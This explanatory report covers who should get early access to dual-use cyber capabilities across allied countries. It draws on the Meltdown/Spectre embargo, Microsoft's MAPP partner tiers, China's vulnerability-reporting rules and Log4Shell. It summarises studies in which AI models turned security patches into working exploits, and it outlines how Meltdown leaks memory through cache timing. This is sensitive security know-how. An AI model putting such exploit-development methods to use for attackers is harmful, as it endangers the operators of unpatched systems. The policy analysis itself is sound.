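# Who gets dual-use cyber capabilities first: ordering defenders' access across allied countries

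## The problem: which defenders should be let in first

Dual-use cyber capabilities are knowledge and tools that help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. They include the details of vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use), exploits (code or procedures that make use of a vulnerability) and, more recently, AI models that find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. Publishing such a capability arms attackers the same day, but keeping it secret leaves the flaws open for attackers to find on their own. Most holders compromise by giving some defenders early access, so they have to choose which defenders and which countries to include.

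The lead time is the period between the first defenders getting access and attackers getting an equivalent capability. How much protection it provides depends on the steps needed to repair a flawed machine.

### From discovery to installation

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides this work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A flaw in the Linux kernel, for example, could go through these phases. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers and, in modified form, Android phones.

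When a researcher finds a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, attackers may have found it already. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review by Google's security firm Mandiant, put the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the fix was released. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean covers only exploited flaws, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower it, so it does not show that attackers beat the fix most of the time. But they beat it often enough that secrecy alone is a poor defence.

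The researcher now reports the flaw to a maintainer, a company, nonprofit or volunteer that can change the source code and issue a fix. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, and an embargo is the agreed period in which only chosen parties know. An embargo of ninety days, with a possible thirty more, became the industry norm. During an embargo, an attacker can still find the flaw independently or steal the report from a recipient, and the risk of theft grows with each added recipient.

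The maintainer then writes a fix, which can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program, a technique called patch diffing. The technique is old, and the introduction to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on this task, cites work from 2008. But it used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In open-source projects, attackers often don't have to wait for the release, because the corrected code appears in a public repository first.

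In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how far AI has shortened that work. An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public but still open on some machines. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Without internet access, the model built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour, 18 days before the Firefox release containing that fix. The test ran on the engine alone, so an attack on the whole browser would have needed further steps. The model also built eight exploits from 21 Microsoft Windows fixes, without source code, at about $2,000 each. Each of these exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On the schedule of Microsoft's automatic update service, all eight would have been ready before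 any device received the fix.

The Linux flaw takes more steps to fix, because Google must add the kernel developers' fix to Android and then to the software for each phone. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested what an attacker could do in the meantime with an off-the-shelf OpenAI model. Starting from public Linux fixes, their system selected 152 flaws likely to affect Android, triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app, and produced 17 exploits that passed an independent check. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and $321, or $1,692 including failures and screening. Fixes for these 17 flaws that reached Google's Pixel phones took a median of 181 days. That median covers only eight pairings of a flaw with a phone, and nine more were still unfixed when the study ended, so the true delay is probably longer. For one flaw, nicknamed GhostLock, an account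 of how to exploit it on Android was published 62 days before the repaired Pixel software came out.

The last step is installing the patch, and operators, the organisations that run the software, such as banks and water utilities, are slow to do it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations in the annual breach study by the telecoms company Verizon took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so AI does not explain the delay.

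*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a mathematical game. The defender has to detect the flaw, build a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the fix and work backwards from it. Each round represents a week, and in each round a step succeeds with some probability *κ*. A step therefore takes 1/*κ* rounds on average, and a chain of steps takes the sum of these. If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker who doesn't wait for the fix needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 rounds. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10, to ship the fix, and then nine more for it to reach every machine.

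With the paper's rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same calculation puts the defender ahead, shipping a fix after about 35 rounds while the attacker is ready after 39. Every step on both sides has become faster since then, and the defender has lost the lead. When only the defender has the newer model for a while, attacks in the game become rarer again, and their frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The probabilities came from a panel of simulated experts, all run on one language model, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the numbers. The game also has a single defender who finds flaws, fixes them and ships the fixes, whereas in reality different organisations do those jobs, often in different countries.

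### One flaw, or a tool that finds flaws

The holder of a capability may give defenders early word of a flaw or early use of a better tool. Landolt and colleagues separate the two by the advantage each gives over attackers: the first creates an information gap, and the second a capability gap.

Knowledge of one flaw becomes less dangerous as operators install the fix, which can take a long time. Shehada and Qian's agent successfully reworked all 17 exploits for newer and neighbouring versions of the Android kernel, at a median cost of $12 to $33, so any machine without the fix remains a target. But each installation removes a target, and an embargo has a natural end.

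A tool that finds vulnerabilities remains useful after those vulnerabilities are fixed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, could fix all 22 and the model would be just as useful against the next program. The same model family had already found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. Each organisation that receives the tool can then find flaws in other people's software and must decide whom to tell about them.

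A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user who abuses it, whereas knowledge of a flaw can't be taken back once someone has it. This control makes it possible to release a model to approved users only, which is called a gated release. Trusted access is a standing scheme that checks users and gives approved ones abilities that others do not get. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks as a main reason why Anthropic released it through Project Glasswing, a gated programme, rather than to everyone. A company has no such control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run them unsupervised. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the term differential access for the general aim of shaping who gets a capability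 so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

### Three kinds of defender

Maintainers have the most obvious claim to go first, since only they can remove the flaw at its source. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers when the people running the software have no remedy. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender's speed at writing and testing fixes affected the outcome more than any other ability. But a flaw often involves several groups of maintainers. The Linux flaw concerns the kernel's developers, then Google, then other phone makers, and a server version of Linux has its own maintainers. Some maintainers are volunteers who may struggle to handle one urgent report, let alone many.

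Operators can answer that a fix protects nobody until they install it. With warning, a hospital can book the downtime, isolate the exposed machines or switch off the affected feature. Warning matters most for equipment that is hard to stop. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controls and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release AI models openly, makes a similar case. It would tie a defender-first release to milestones, including tested patches, protected assets and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix, rather than to a date alone. The objection to letting operators in first is that there are so many of them, and a secret shared with every bank and water utility will not stay secret for long.

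National cyber agencies are government bodies that warn and help a country's defenders. Their incident teams are often called CSIRTs or CERTs. Many of these agencies do the work that CERT/CC assigns to a coordinator: receiving reports, ranking them and organising the response when a flaw affects many products. An agency can reach a regional water company that foreign software firms may not know about, and it knows which failures would hurt the country most. However, it usually cannot write the fix, and its government may also run an intelligence service that exploits unfixed flaws.

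These claims conflict. A bank that hears of a flaw a month before the fix exists can do little except switch systems off, and may leak the news. If the maintainer keeps quiet until the fix is ready, the bank and the attackers start preparing on the same day.

When the capability is an AI model, it also matters what the chosen defenders are allowed to do with it. Evaluation access is permission to test a model's abilities, and operational access is permission to use it to defend one's own systems. A minister who announces that the country "has access" to a model could mean either. Landolt and colleagues give an example of each with the same model, Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. The test was useful because the government learned how urgent the problem was,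 but it didn't fix any vulnerabilities. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release.

### Why borders matter

A Firefox flaw is the same in Lisbon and Chicago, and a fix from one maintainer works in both. But the rules about who may be told of the flaw, or use the tool that found it, apply only within a country's borders.

Export law is the bluntest of these rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, and defenders in allied countries lost access without warning.

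Reporting duties, by contrast, force disclosure. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules, in force since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A company with customers in Europe may therefore have to tell European authorities about a flaw before it tells anyone else, even if it would have preferred a different order.

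Governments also decide whom to trust country by country. A January 2025 US rule on advanced chips and AI models gave eighteen close allies preferential access, capped most other countries' imports of computing power, and almost entirely shut out countries under arms embargoes. Some of the capped countries were also allies, and they objected. The next administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations took effect.

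It is also not settled who should decide which defenders go first. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum observes that Anthropic was "behaving like a regulator" by restricting Mythos, while the White House opposed the company's request to give more organisations access.

### Three costs

Under any order of access, the capability can leak to attackers through the defenders who receive it. A recipient may be careless, disloyal or hacked. The early fix can leak too, and a skilled reader can tell from it where the flaw was.

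Giving access to fewer defenders reduces that risk but risks harming those excluded, since attackers keep targeting whoever is unprotected. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow the term "trailing edge" from research on poorly funded organisations that face better-armed attackers and cannot adopt AI defences. They argue that a whole country can end up in this position if its adversaries attack with the best models and another state's export decision keeps those models from its defenders. They also concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems, which better access alone would not fix. Exclusion therefore mainly harms operators that could have used the access they were refused.

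The third harm develops more slowly, as excluded countries start to build or buy their own capability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the power to deny others its GPS signal, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The United States also limited exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but largely gave up the limits as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Neither precedent fits exactly. Two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, so most allies can't build a rival and are more likely to buy elsewhere or download an open-weight model. The original holder then loses any influence it had over how those defenders, and anyone they share with, use the tool.

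## The Meltdown and Spectre embargo of 2017 and 2018

From June 2017 to January 2018, a group of technology companies kept two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, secret while they worked on fixes. The flaws affected most computers then in use, from laptops to cloud servers. The companies themselves decided whom to tell, and some large Chinese firms knew before the US government's incident response team did. The flaws became public six days earlier than planned, before some defenders had begun to prepare, though others had been preparing for months.

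### Two flaws in the processor

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. But as Communications of the ACM explains, data that the processor accessed can stay in its cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can find out what is there by timing its reads.

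A Meltdown attack uses that trace to read memory belonging to the operating system. The attacker's program tries to read a byte of that memory. A vulnerable processor fetches the byte and starts the next instructions before it finishes checking whether the program has permission. Those instructions use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to pick one of 256 places in the program's own memory and load it into the cache. The check then fails and the processor discards the byte, but the chosen place is still in the cache. The program times a read from each of the 256 places, and the position of the fastest one reveals the byte's value.

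In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to make wrong predictions while running the victim's program, causing that program to leak its data through the cache. Meltdown affected most Intel processors, some Arm designs and apparently no AMD ones, while Spectre affected chips from all three companies.

Both attacks require the attacker's code to run on the target machine. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), the manager of vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC told the US Senate that shared cloud servers were therefore the most exposed, because they run strangers' programs side by side. A malicious web page could also run the code in a visitor's browser.

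No company could repair the flaws alone, because the circuits of an installed chip cannot be changed. To block Meltdown, operating system makers had to hide the system's memory from ordinary programs. Blocking some Spectre attacks required new microcode, the processor's own low-level instructions. Intel could write microcode for its chips, but because it sells components, it relied on computer makers to deliver the update. Arm only licenses designs to other manufacturers. Schneier observed in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that this dependence on many companies makes it much harder to keep a flaw secret while they write patches. The patches only reduced the danger, since fully repairing most of the flaws required new hardware.

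### Seven months of secrecy

Horn, a researcher in Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). According to Intel's letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Intel, 2018), Project Zero extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline from the end of August to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing fixes.

Other people found the flaws in the meantime. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working exploit on 3 December and wrote to Intel the same day (The Verge, *Keeping Spectre Secret*, 2018). Nine days later, Intel told the team that it already knew and gave them a date when they could publish.

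The repair work was also visible to anyone who followed Linux's public code. In November, developers posted a large set of changes that separated the kernel's memory from that of other programs. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, wrote in December that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure". On 26 December an AMD engineer asked on a public mailing list for AMD's chips to be exempted, explaining that the chips did not let speculative memory references reach more privileged data. That explanation pointed expert readers to the flaw.

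On 1 January a blog post, python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), concluded from the signs that nearly all current processors had an embargoed flaw. The Register, a British technology site, ran the story the next day. On 3 January Google (2018) published the details, citing existing reports and growing speculation. As far as anyone has shown, no recipient had passed the secret on. Outsiders worked it out from the fix and from one engineer's unguarded explanation.

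### Who knew before the public

The best evidence on who knew about the flaws during the embargo comes from the answers Congress demanded from the companies. Intel's letter describes its customers by type without naming them. *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018) gives Arm's account to a Senate hearing in July 2018. CyberScoop covered the hearing in *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Several names come only from the press, chiefly from a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fox Business published as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Google's account comes from an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

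| Organisation | When it learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Arm | 1 June 2017 | Horn's own account |
| Firms that design their own chips on Arm's architecture | Within 10 days | Kim, to the Senate |
| Google's incident response team | Mid-July 2017 | Its engineer, in TechTarget |
| Some computer makers and cloud providers | Once fixes were far enough along | Intel's letter, without names or dates |
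| Lenovo (China) | Before 3 January 2018 | Its spokeswoman, in Fox Business |
| Alibaba (China) | Before 3 January | An unnamed source, in Fox Business |
| Huawei (China) | Before 3 January | The Senate committee's chairman, in CyberScoop |
| Firms that use Arm's finished designs | January 2018 | Kim, to the Senate |
| US-CERT (the US government's incident team) and CERT/CC | 3 January, from the publication | Intel's letter |

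The US National Security Agency (NSA) did not know either, according to a public message from the White House's top cybersecurity official. However, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that one company, IBM, reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*. If so, the warning did not reach the Department of Homeland Security staff who dealt with such flaws, since an official there said they learned about Meltdown and Spectre from the news.

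The claim that the Chinese government knew about the flaws is an inference. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" because the Chinese authorities monitor such companies' communications. Alibaba said the idea that it had shared the information was baseless, and the researchers the Journal consulted had no evidence of misuse. China did not require companies to report flaws to the state until 2021. The documented involvement of Chinese companies is still awkward for a government that sorts countries into friends and rivals. Lenovo makes computers and Huawei designs chips, so both plausibly had repairs to make, and Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". Under a rule that admits whoever can fix the flaw, companies qualify regardless of nationality.

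No one seems to have chosen the list as a whole. Project Zero told only the chip makers, and its email made them responsible for telling anyone else who needed to know. According to TechTarget, the chip makers overlooked that line and assumed that Google's own engineers already knew. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reported that Google also left any contact with governments to the chip makers. Intel planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but that was too late.

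Open-source projects also received uneven treatment. FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December 2017. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, complained at a conference in August 2018 that Intel had kept the commercial Linux distributors from talking to one another and had left out Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux that many servers use.

### What the head start was worth

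Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected, but smaller rivals could not say the same. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill, technology chief of the cloud company Joyent, in the report Fox Business carried. DigitalOcean was still testing its fix on 19 January, and Rackspace had several teams working on the problem later that month.

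The recorded harm to these companies is exposure and lost working time. No one has tied a break-in to the delay, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because Kim told the Senate that Arm could not detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws. The surprise also led US-CERT to give inconsistent advice. It first pointed defenders to an advisory that said only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, then told them to patch.

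Many of the patches were faulty. Intel's microcode made machines unstable, a Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting, and an early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion attributed such failures to the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, to a lack of lead time. According to an account in All About Circuits, many people were still testing on 3 January because they expected to have until the ninth, which supports the second explanation. But Intel and Microsoft released faulty patches despite being among the first to know, and longer notice would have helped Joyent more than it helped them.

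Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, shows the same unevenness over days instead of months. This flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source software that encrypted much of the web's traffic, let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory. A Google researcher found it, and Google reportedly began protecting its own servers before telling OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The network company Cloudflare also installed a fix about a week before the public disclosure. Yahoo learned of the flaw when the public did, on 7 April, and within a day outsiders were reading its users' passwords. OpenSSL had published in a hurry because a Finnish company had independently found the flaw.

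Operators had more to gain from early notice of Heartbleed than of Meltdown. The Heartbleed fix was small and worked almost everywhere, so a warned operator could act at once. A cloud company that heard of Meltdown in June 2017 would have had to wait months for a patch.

### The case for a small circle

In its defence, Intel argued that telling more companies would not have produced fixes any faster and would have raised the risk that attackers learned of the flaws first. On critical infrastructure, it argued that most industrial control systems were at low risk because they do not run untrusted code.

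Manion's testimony partly supports Intel's reasoning. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" and advised operators of safety-critical equipment not to install the updates without significant testing. A power station therefore lost little by hearing late, although its staff still had to work out whether the flaws affected them. Intel's reasoning is much weaker for the smaller cloud companies, which were among those most at risk because they ran strangers' code on shared machines. They also had customized systems to adapt and test. Intel had in effect accepted this need for early notice when it gave larger cloud providers time to test and install the fixes.

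The danger of leaks is real but hard to measure. Manion knew of no leaks by US-CERT or its sister teams in the US government, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. This counts only leaks that someone traced, and it comes from an organisation that wanted to be included in the embargo. Still, the companies' record is no better, since the small group that knew about Meltdown and Spectre failed to keep them secret until the embargo was due to end.

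Manion proposed an order of notification that follows the supply chain:

1. The original makers of the flawed component, here Intel, AMD and Arm.
2. The companies that build on it and must change their own products, such as Microsoft and Apple.
3. In rare and severe cases, large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and national incident teams.

Manion added that the more parties an embargo includes, the shorter it should be. If, for example, every recipient has the same small chance of leaking in any given week, telling ten companies for thirty weeks carries about the same risk as telling a hundred for three. Adding a hundred operators for only the final week would raise that risk by about a third.

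An early leak can remove most or all of the benefit of late notice. Operators due to hear a week before 9 January would have had one day's warning, because the flaws became public six days early. Microsoft's scheme for warning governments gives five days' notice, as Manion pointed out, which would have been too late. Notice tied to a planned publication date therefore needs a margin, or a second trigger such as the first public rumours. By that test, the third group should have heard in November or December, when the Linux changes were already attracting attention.

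The third group is harder to choose when several countries are involved. Manion asked which governments a company should tell, given that a government can be both a customer and a regulator. One option was to choose governments that companies trusted to keep the secret and use it only for defence. Another was a formal network of national incident teams with agreed rules on sharing. CERT/CC already shared some cases with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, but it did not believe a single global coordinator could handle every case.

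The companies' actual response was narrower. When researchers found a further variant later in 2018, Arm gave affected users of its finished designs about a month's warning and flew its chief architect from Cambridge, in Britain, to brief the US Department of Homeland Security before publication. Kim mentioned no such briefing for any other government. In Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan called for ways to make the government's equipment suppliers report flaws to the department promptly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* announced that the leaders of both committees had written to CERT/CC about better coordination. The governments whose complaints had the most effect were those with power over the companies.

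### Telling skill from luck

A single embargo can end well because people handled it well or because no attacker happened to be looking. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC proposed a way to separate the two in 2021, in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* They reduce the history of a flaw to six events:

- V: the vendor, meaning the maker of the product, learns of the flaw.
- F: a fix is ready.
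- D: users have installed the fix.
- P: the public learns of the flaw.
- X: an exploit becomes public.
- A: attacks occur.

In the model, a vendor must learn of a flaw (V) before a fix is ready (F), and the fix must be ready before it is deployed (D). The model also assumes that a vendor learns of a flaw as soon as the public does, and that a public exploit immediately makes the flaw public. These constraints leave 70 possible orders. Householder and Spring list twelve desirable orderings of pairs of events. V, F and D should each come before public awareness (P), a public exploit (X) and attacks (A), which gives nine. The other three are P before X, P before A, and X before A.

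For the luck baseline, they treat every event that could come next as equally likely. Take the wish that a fix be ready before the public knows (F before P). At the start V, P, X or A can happen, each with probability 1/4. Only three routes then reach F before P:

- V, F: 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16
- V, A, F: 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/48
- A, V, F: 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36

These add up to 1/9. Luck alone would have users install the fix before publication (D before P) in only 1 case in 27. Skill is the improvement on luck as a share of the improvement possible:

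skill = (observed rate − luck rate) / (1 − luck rate)

A vendor with a fix ready before publication in 90% of its cases would score (0.90 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.89. A vendor with a fix ready in a ninth of its cases, or about 0.11, would score zero.

The equal probabilities are a convention, not a measurement, so a score is better for comparing vendors or years than as an absolute grade. A score also needs a long record of cases. Applied loosely to Meltdown, though, the model shows how differently one embargo can turn out for different parties. Amazon had protected most of its cloud before the public knew, while Joyent learned of the flaw on the day of publication, before it had any fix to install. The companies were also lucky that the Graz team, which had a working exploit a month before publication, chose to report it.

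### Embargo rules, then and in 2026

Intel's letter listed CERT/CC's guide among the standards it had followed. Manion, whose team wrote the guide, told the Senate that the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks. Both claims could be true, because the guide leaves the length of an embargo and the choice of recipients to judgement. CERT/CC first published the guide in August 2017, in the middle of the embargo, and now revises it as a set of web pages. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, issued guidelines for cases with many vendors in June 2017 and updated them in 2020. Like the guide, they are voluntary, and they advise participants to prepare for an early leak and to bring in a coordinator where one would help.

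The private mailing list for Linux distributors, which package Linux for users, has firmer rules. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, an embargo there may last at most 14 days, and fewer than seven is preferred. To join, a distributor must serve users outside its organisation and show at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Requiring prompt fixes is sensible because a slow distributor would add to the risk of a leak without protecting many people. Anyone reporting a kernel flaw must first go to the kernel's security team and wait for a fix, so that distributors can use the 14 days for packaging and testing.

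Embargoes on the list can run close to the limit. Openwall's records for early 2026 include embargoes of 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days. The last exceeded the limit while distributors waited for fixes to appear in the main Linux code.

AI has since led some projects to question even these short periods. According to GNOME (2026), which develops a desktop for Linux, the Linux kernel project now immediately discloses reports that seem to be AI-generated, reasoning that attackers can presumably find the same flaws with the same tools. GNOME thought this extreme and unkind to maintainers, but cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30. CPANSec's *Revised disclosure delay* (2026) explains that the security group for the programming language Perl cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14 so that users could protect themselves even without a fix. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026)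 lists several projects whose maintainers, flooded with reports, doubt that an embargo on an AI-found flaw is worth the effort.

Their reasoning works well for an ordinary software bug that one maintainer can fix in days, but poorly for a processor flaw. Several of the world's largest companies worked for seven months on fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, and some of the fixes were still faulty. A similar flaw found by AI today would take just as long to fix, and someone else would be more likely to find it in the meantime.

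## Early warnings that reach a state: Microsoft's partner programme and reporting laws

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft warns security companies around the world about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. It keeps a permanent list of recipients with written conditions, whereas the companies behind the Meltdown embargo improvised their list for one emergency. Some MAPP recipients are Chinese, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required firms to report flaws to the government within two days. The European Union introduced its own reporting duty in September 2026. Under such laws, a government can learn of a flaw early even if the company with the details would never have chosen to share them.

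### What Microsoft's partners receive

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) began in 2008 and serves makers of antivirus and intrusion-prevention products. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Until operators install them, security products can block attacks if their makers know what to look for. Under Microsoft's current terms, partners receive technical details of the flaws, lists of malicious web addresses and files, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to trigger a flaw.

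To join Microsoft's partner programme, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe until release. It must write its own protections, and it may not sell attack tools, even for legitimate penetration testing. It must also disclose any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties. After each monthly release, partners send Microsoft feedback within ten days and, at thirty days, a list of the flaws they covered.

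| Tier | Notice before the monthly fixes | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms under a law or policy that makes them report flaws; they get general information and no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners with no such duty that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
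| Validate | By invitation; no set time | Highly trusted partners with no such duty, which test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft's page is inconsistent about new partners. They all start at six hours in its table, but those without a reporting duty start at 24 hours in its text. National incident teams can join a separate branch for responders, which provides threat data but not the early guidance.

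Under an older version of its terms, Microsoft had three partner tiers, gave every new partner 24 hours' warning and did not ask about reporting laws. It added the six-hour tier after one proven leak and two suspected ones.

### One proven leak and two suspected ones

In 2012 Microsoft investigated a leak of confidential MAPP data and announced in its *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft removed the company and tightened its controls, starting with that year's May release. The leak had exposed a major Windows vulnerability, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal as *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). This is the only one of the three cases in which Microsoft has publicly confirmed a leak and named the company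 responsible.

In the second case, in 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. Microsoft blamed the campaign on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group. It compromised tens of thousands of organisations, according to a brief from FDD, a Washington think-tank (2025). As far as the public record shows, Microsoft never announced a finding against any of the partners.

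In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The victims included the agency that designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state and investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked details of the flaws. Its spokesman, David Cuddy, would not comment on the findings but said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) also describes the link to a leak as "believed". Suspicious timing doesn't prove a leak, because attackers also find flaws independently or work backwards from earlier fixes.

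Without settling the question, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a change that became public in August 2025. Those partners would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fixes. The change affected at least a dozen Chinese companies, which had been receiving details at least 24 hours before the fixes.

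The current terms are slightly more generous, giving those partners the general description six hours before the release. Microsoft's list of partners still includes Alibaba, Baidu, Antiy and several other Chinese firms. Six hours used to be very little time to turn a description into an attack, but the short window is less reassuring now that Anthropic's model has quickly turned Firefox fixes into exploits. That model worked from the actual fixes, though, and these partners get much less information.

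### China's two-day rule

The Chinese rules took effect on 1 September 2021 and are still in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think-tank, translates the main articles. A company that discovers or learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must give the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and scope, according to the technology site The Stack. Companies that fail to report face fines.

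The rules also restrict what someone who finds a flaw can disclose, and to whom. Nobody may publish details before a fix is available, or release tools built to exploit the flaw for harmful purposes. Most Western researchers would accept those limits as good practice. But the rules also forbid sharing the information with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, according to Digital Watch's *China's new vulnerability disclosure rules go into effect*. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a Windows flaw may therefore tell Microsoft but not CERT/CC or a German bank.

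Scott and colleagues point out that the rules also set no minimum severity and don't make clear who counts as a "network product provider" or how the duty applies to multinationals or open-source code. They suspect that the vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets the government enforce the rules when it suits. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a flaw in Microsoft's software that a Chinese security company hears about through MAPP. In *Sleight of hand*, a later Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) interpret the rules as covering the products that companies use as well as those they make. Microsoft's tiers are based on the cautious assumption that such a partner may have to report.

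The two-day reporting deadline alone does not explain why Microsoft cut partners' advance notice from 24 hours to six. A partner with 24 hours' notice could wait until the fix was out and still report on time, while a partner with five days' notice would have to report before the fix. But even a company with short notice can still report immediately, and officials can press it to do so.

Long embargoes have a bigger problem, because the ministry could learn of a flaw before the US government does. Had the rules existed in 2017, Lenovo would have had to tell the ministry about Meltdown within two days of learning of it, while the US government's incident team heard only when the flaw was made public.

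Multinationals may also be subject to conflicting Chinese and US laws. *US China tech*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, says that the Chinese reporting duty covers subsidiaries of US groups, while US export rules restrict the sharing of some cybersecurity information. Complying with both within two days would be hard, and breaching the US rules can lead to prosecution.

### Log4Shell: telling the maintainer first

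In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business, found a severe flaw, later called Log4Shell, in Log4j, a free component that programs use to log their activity. By one estimate that Scott and colleagues cite, a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable, and an attacker could exploit some of them by typing a message into a game's chat window. On 24 November Chen privately emailed the details to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j. By 9 December Chen had written again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on security forums.

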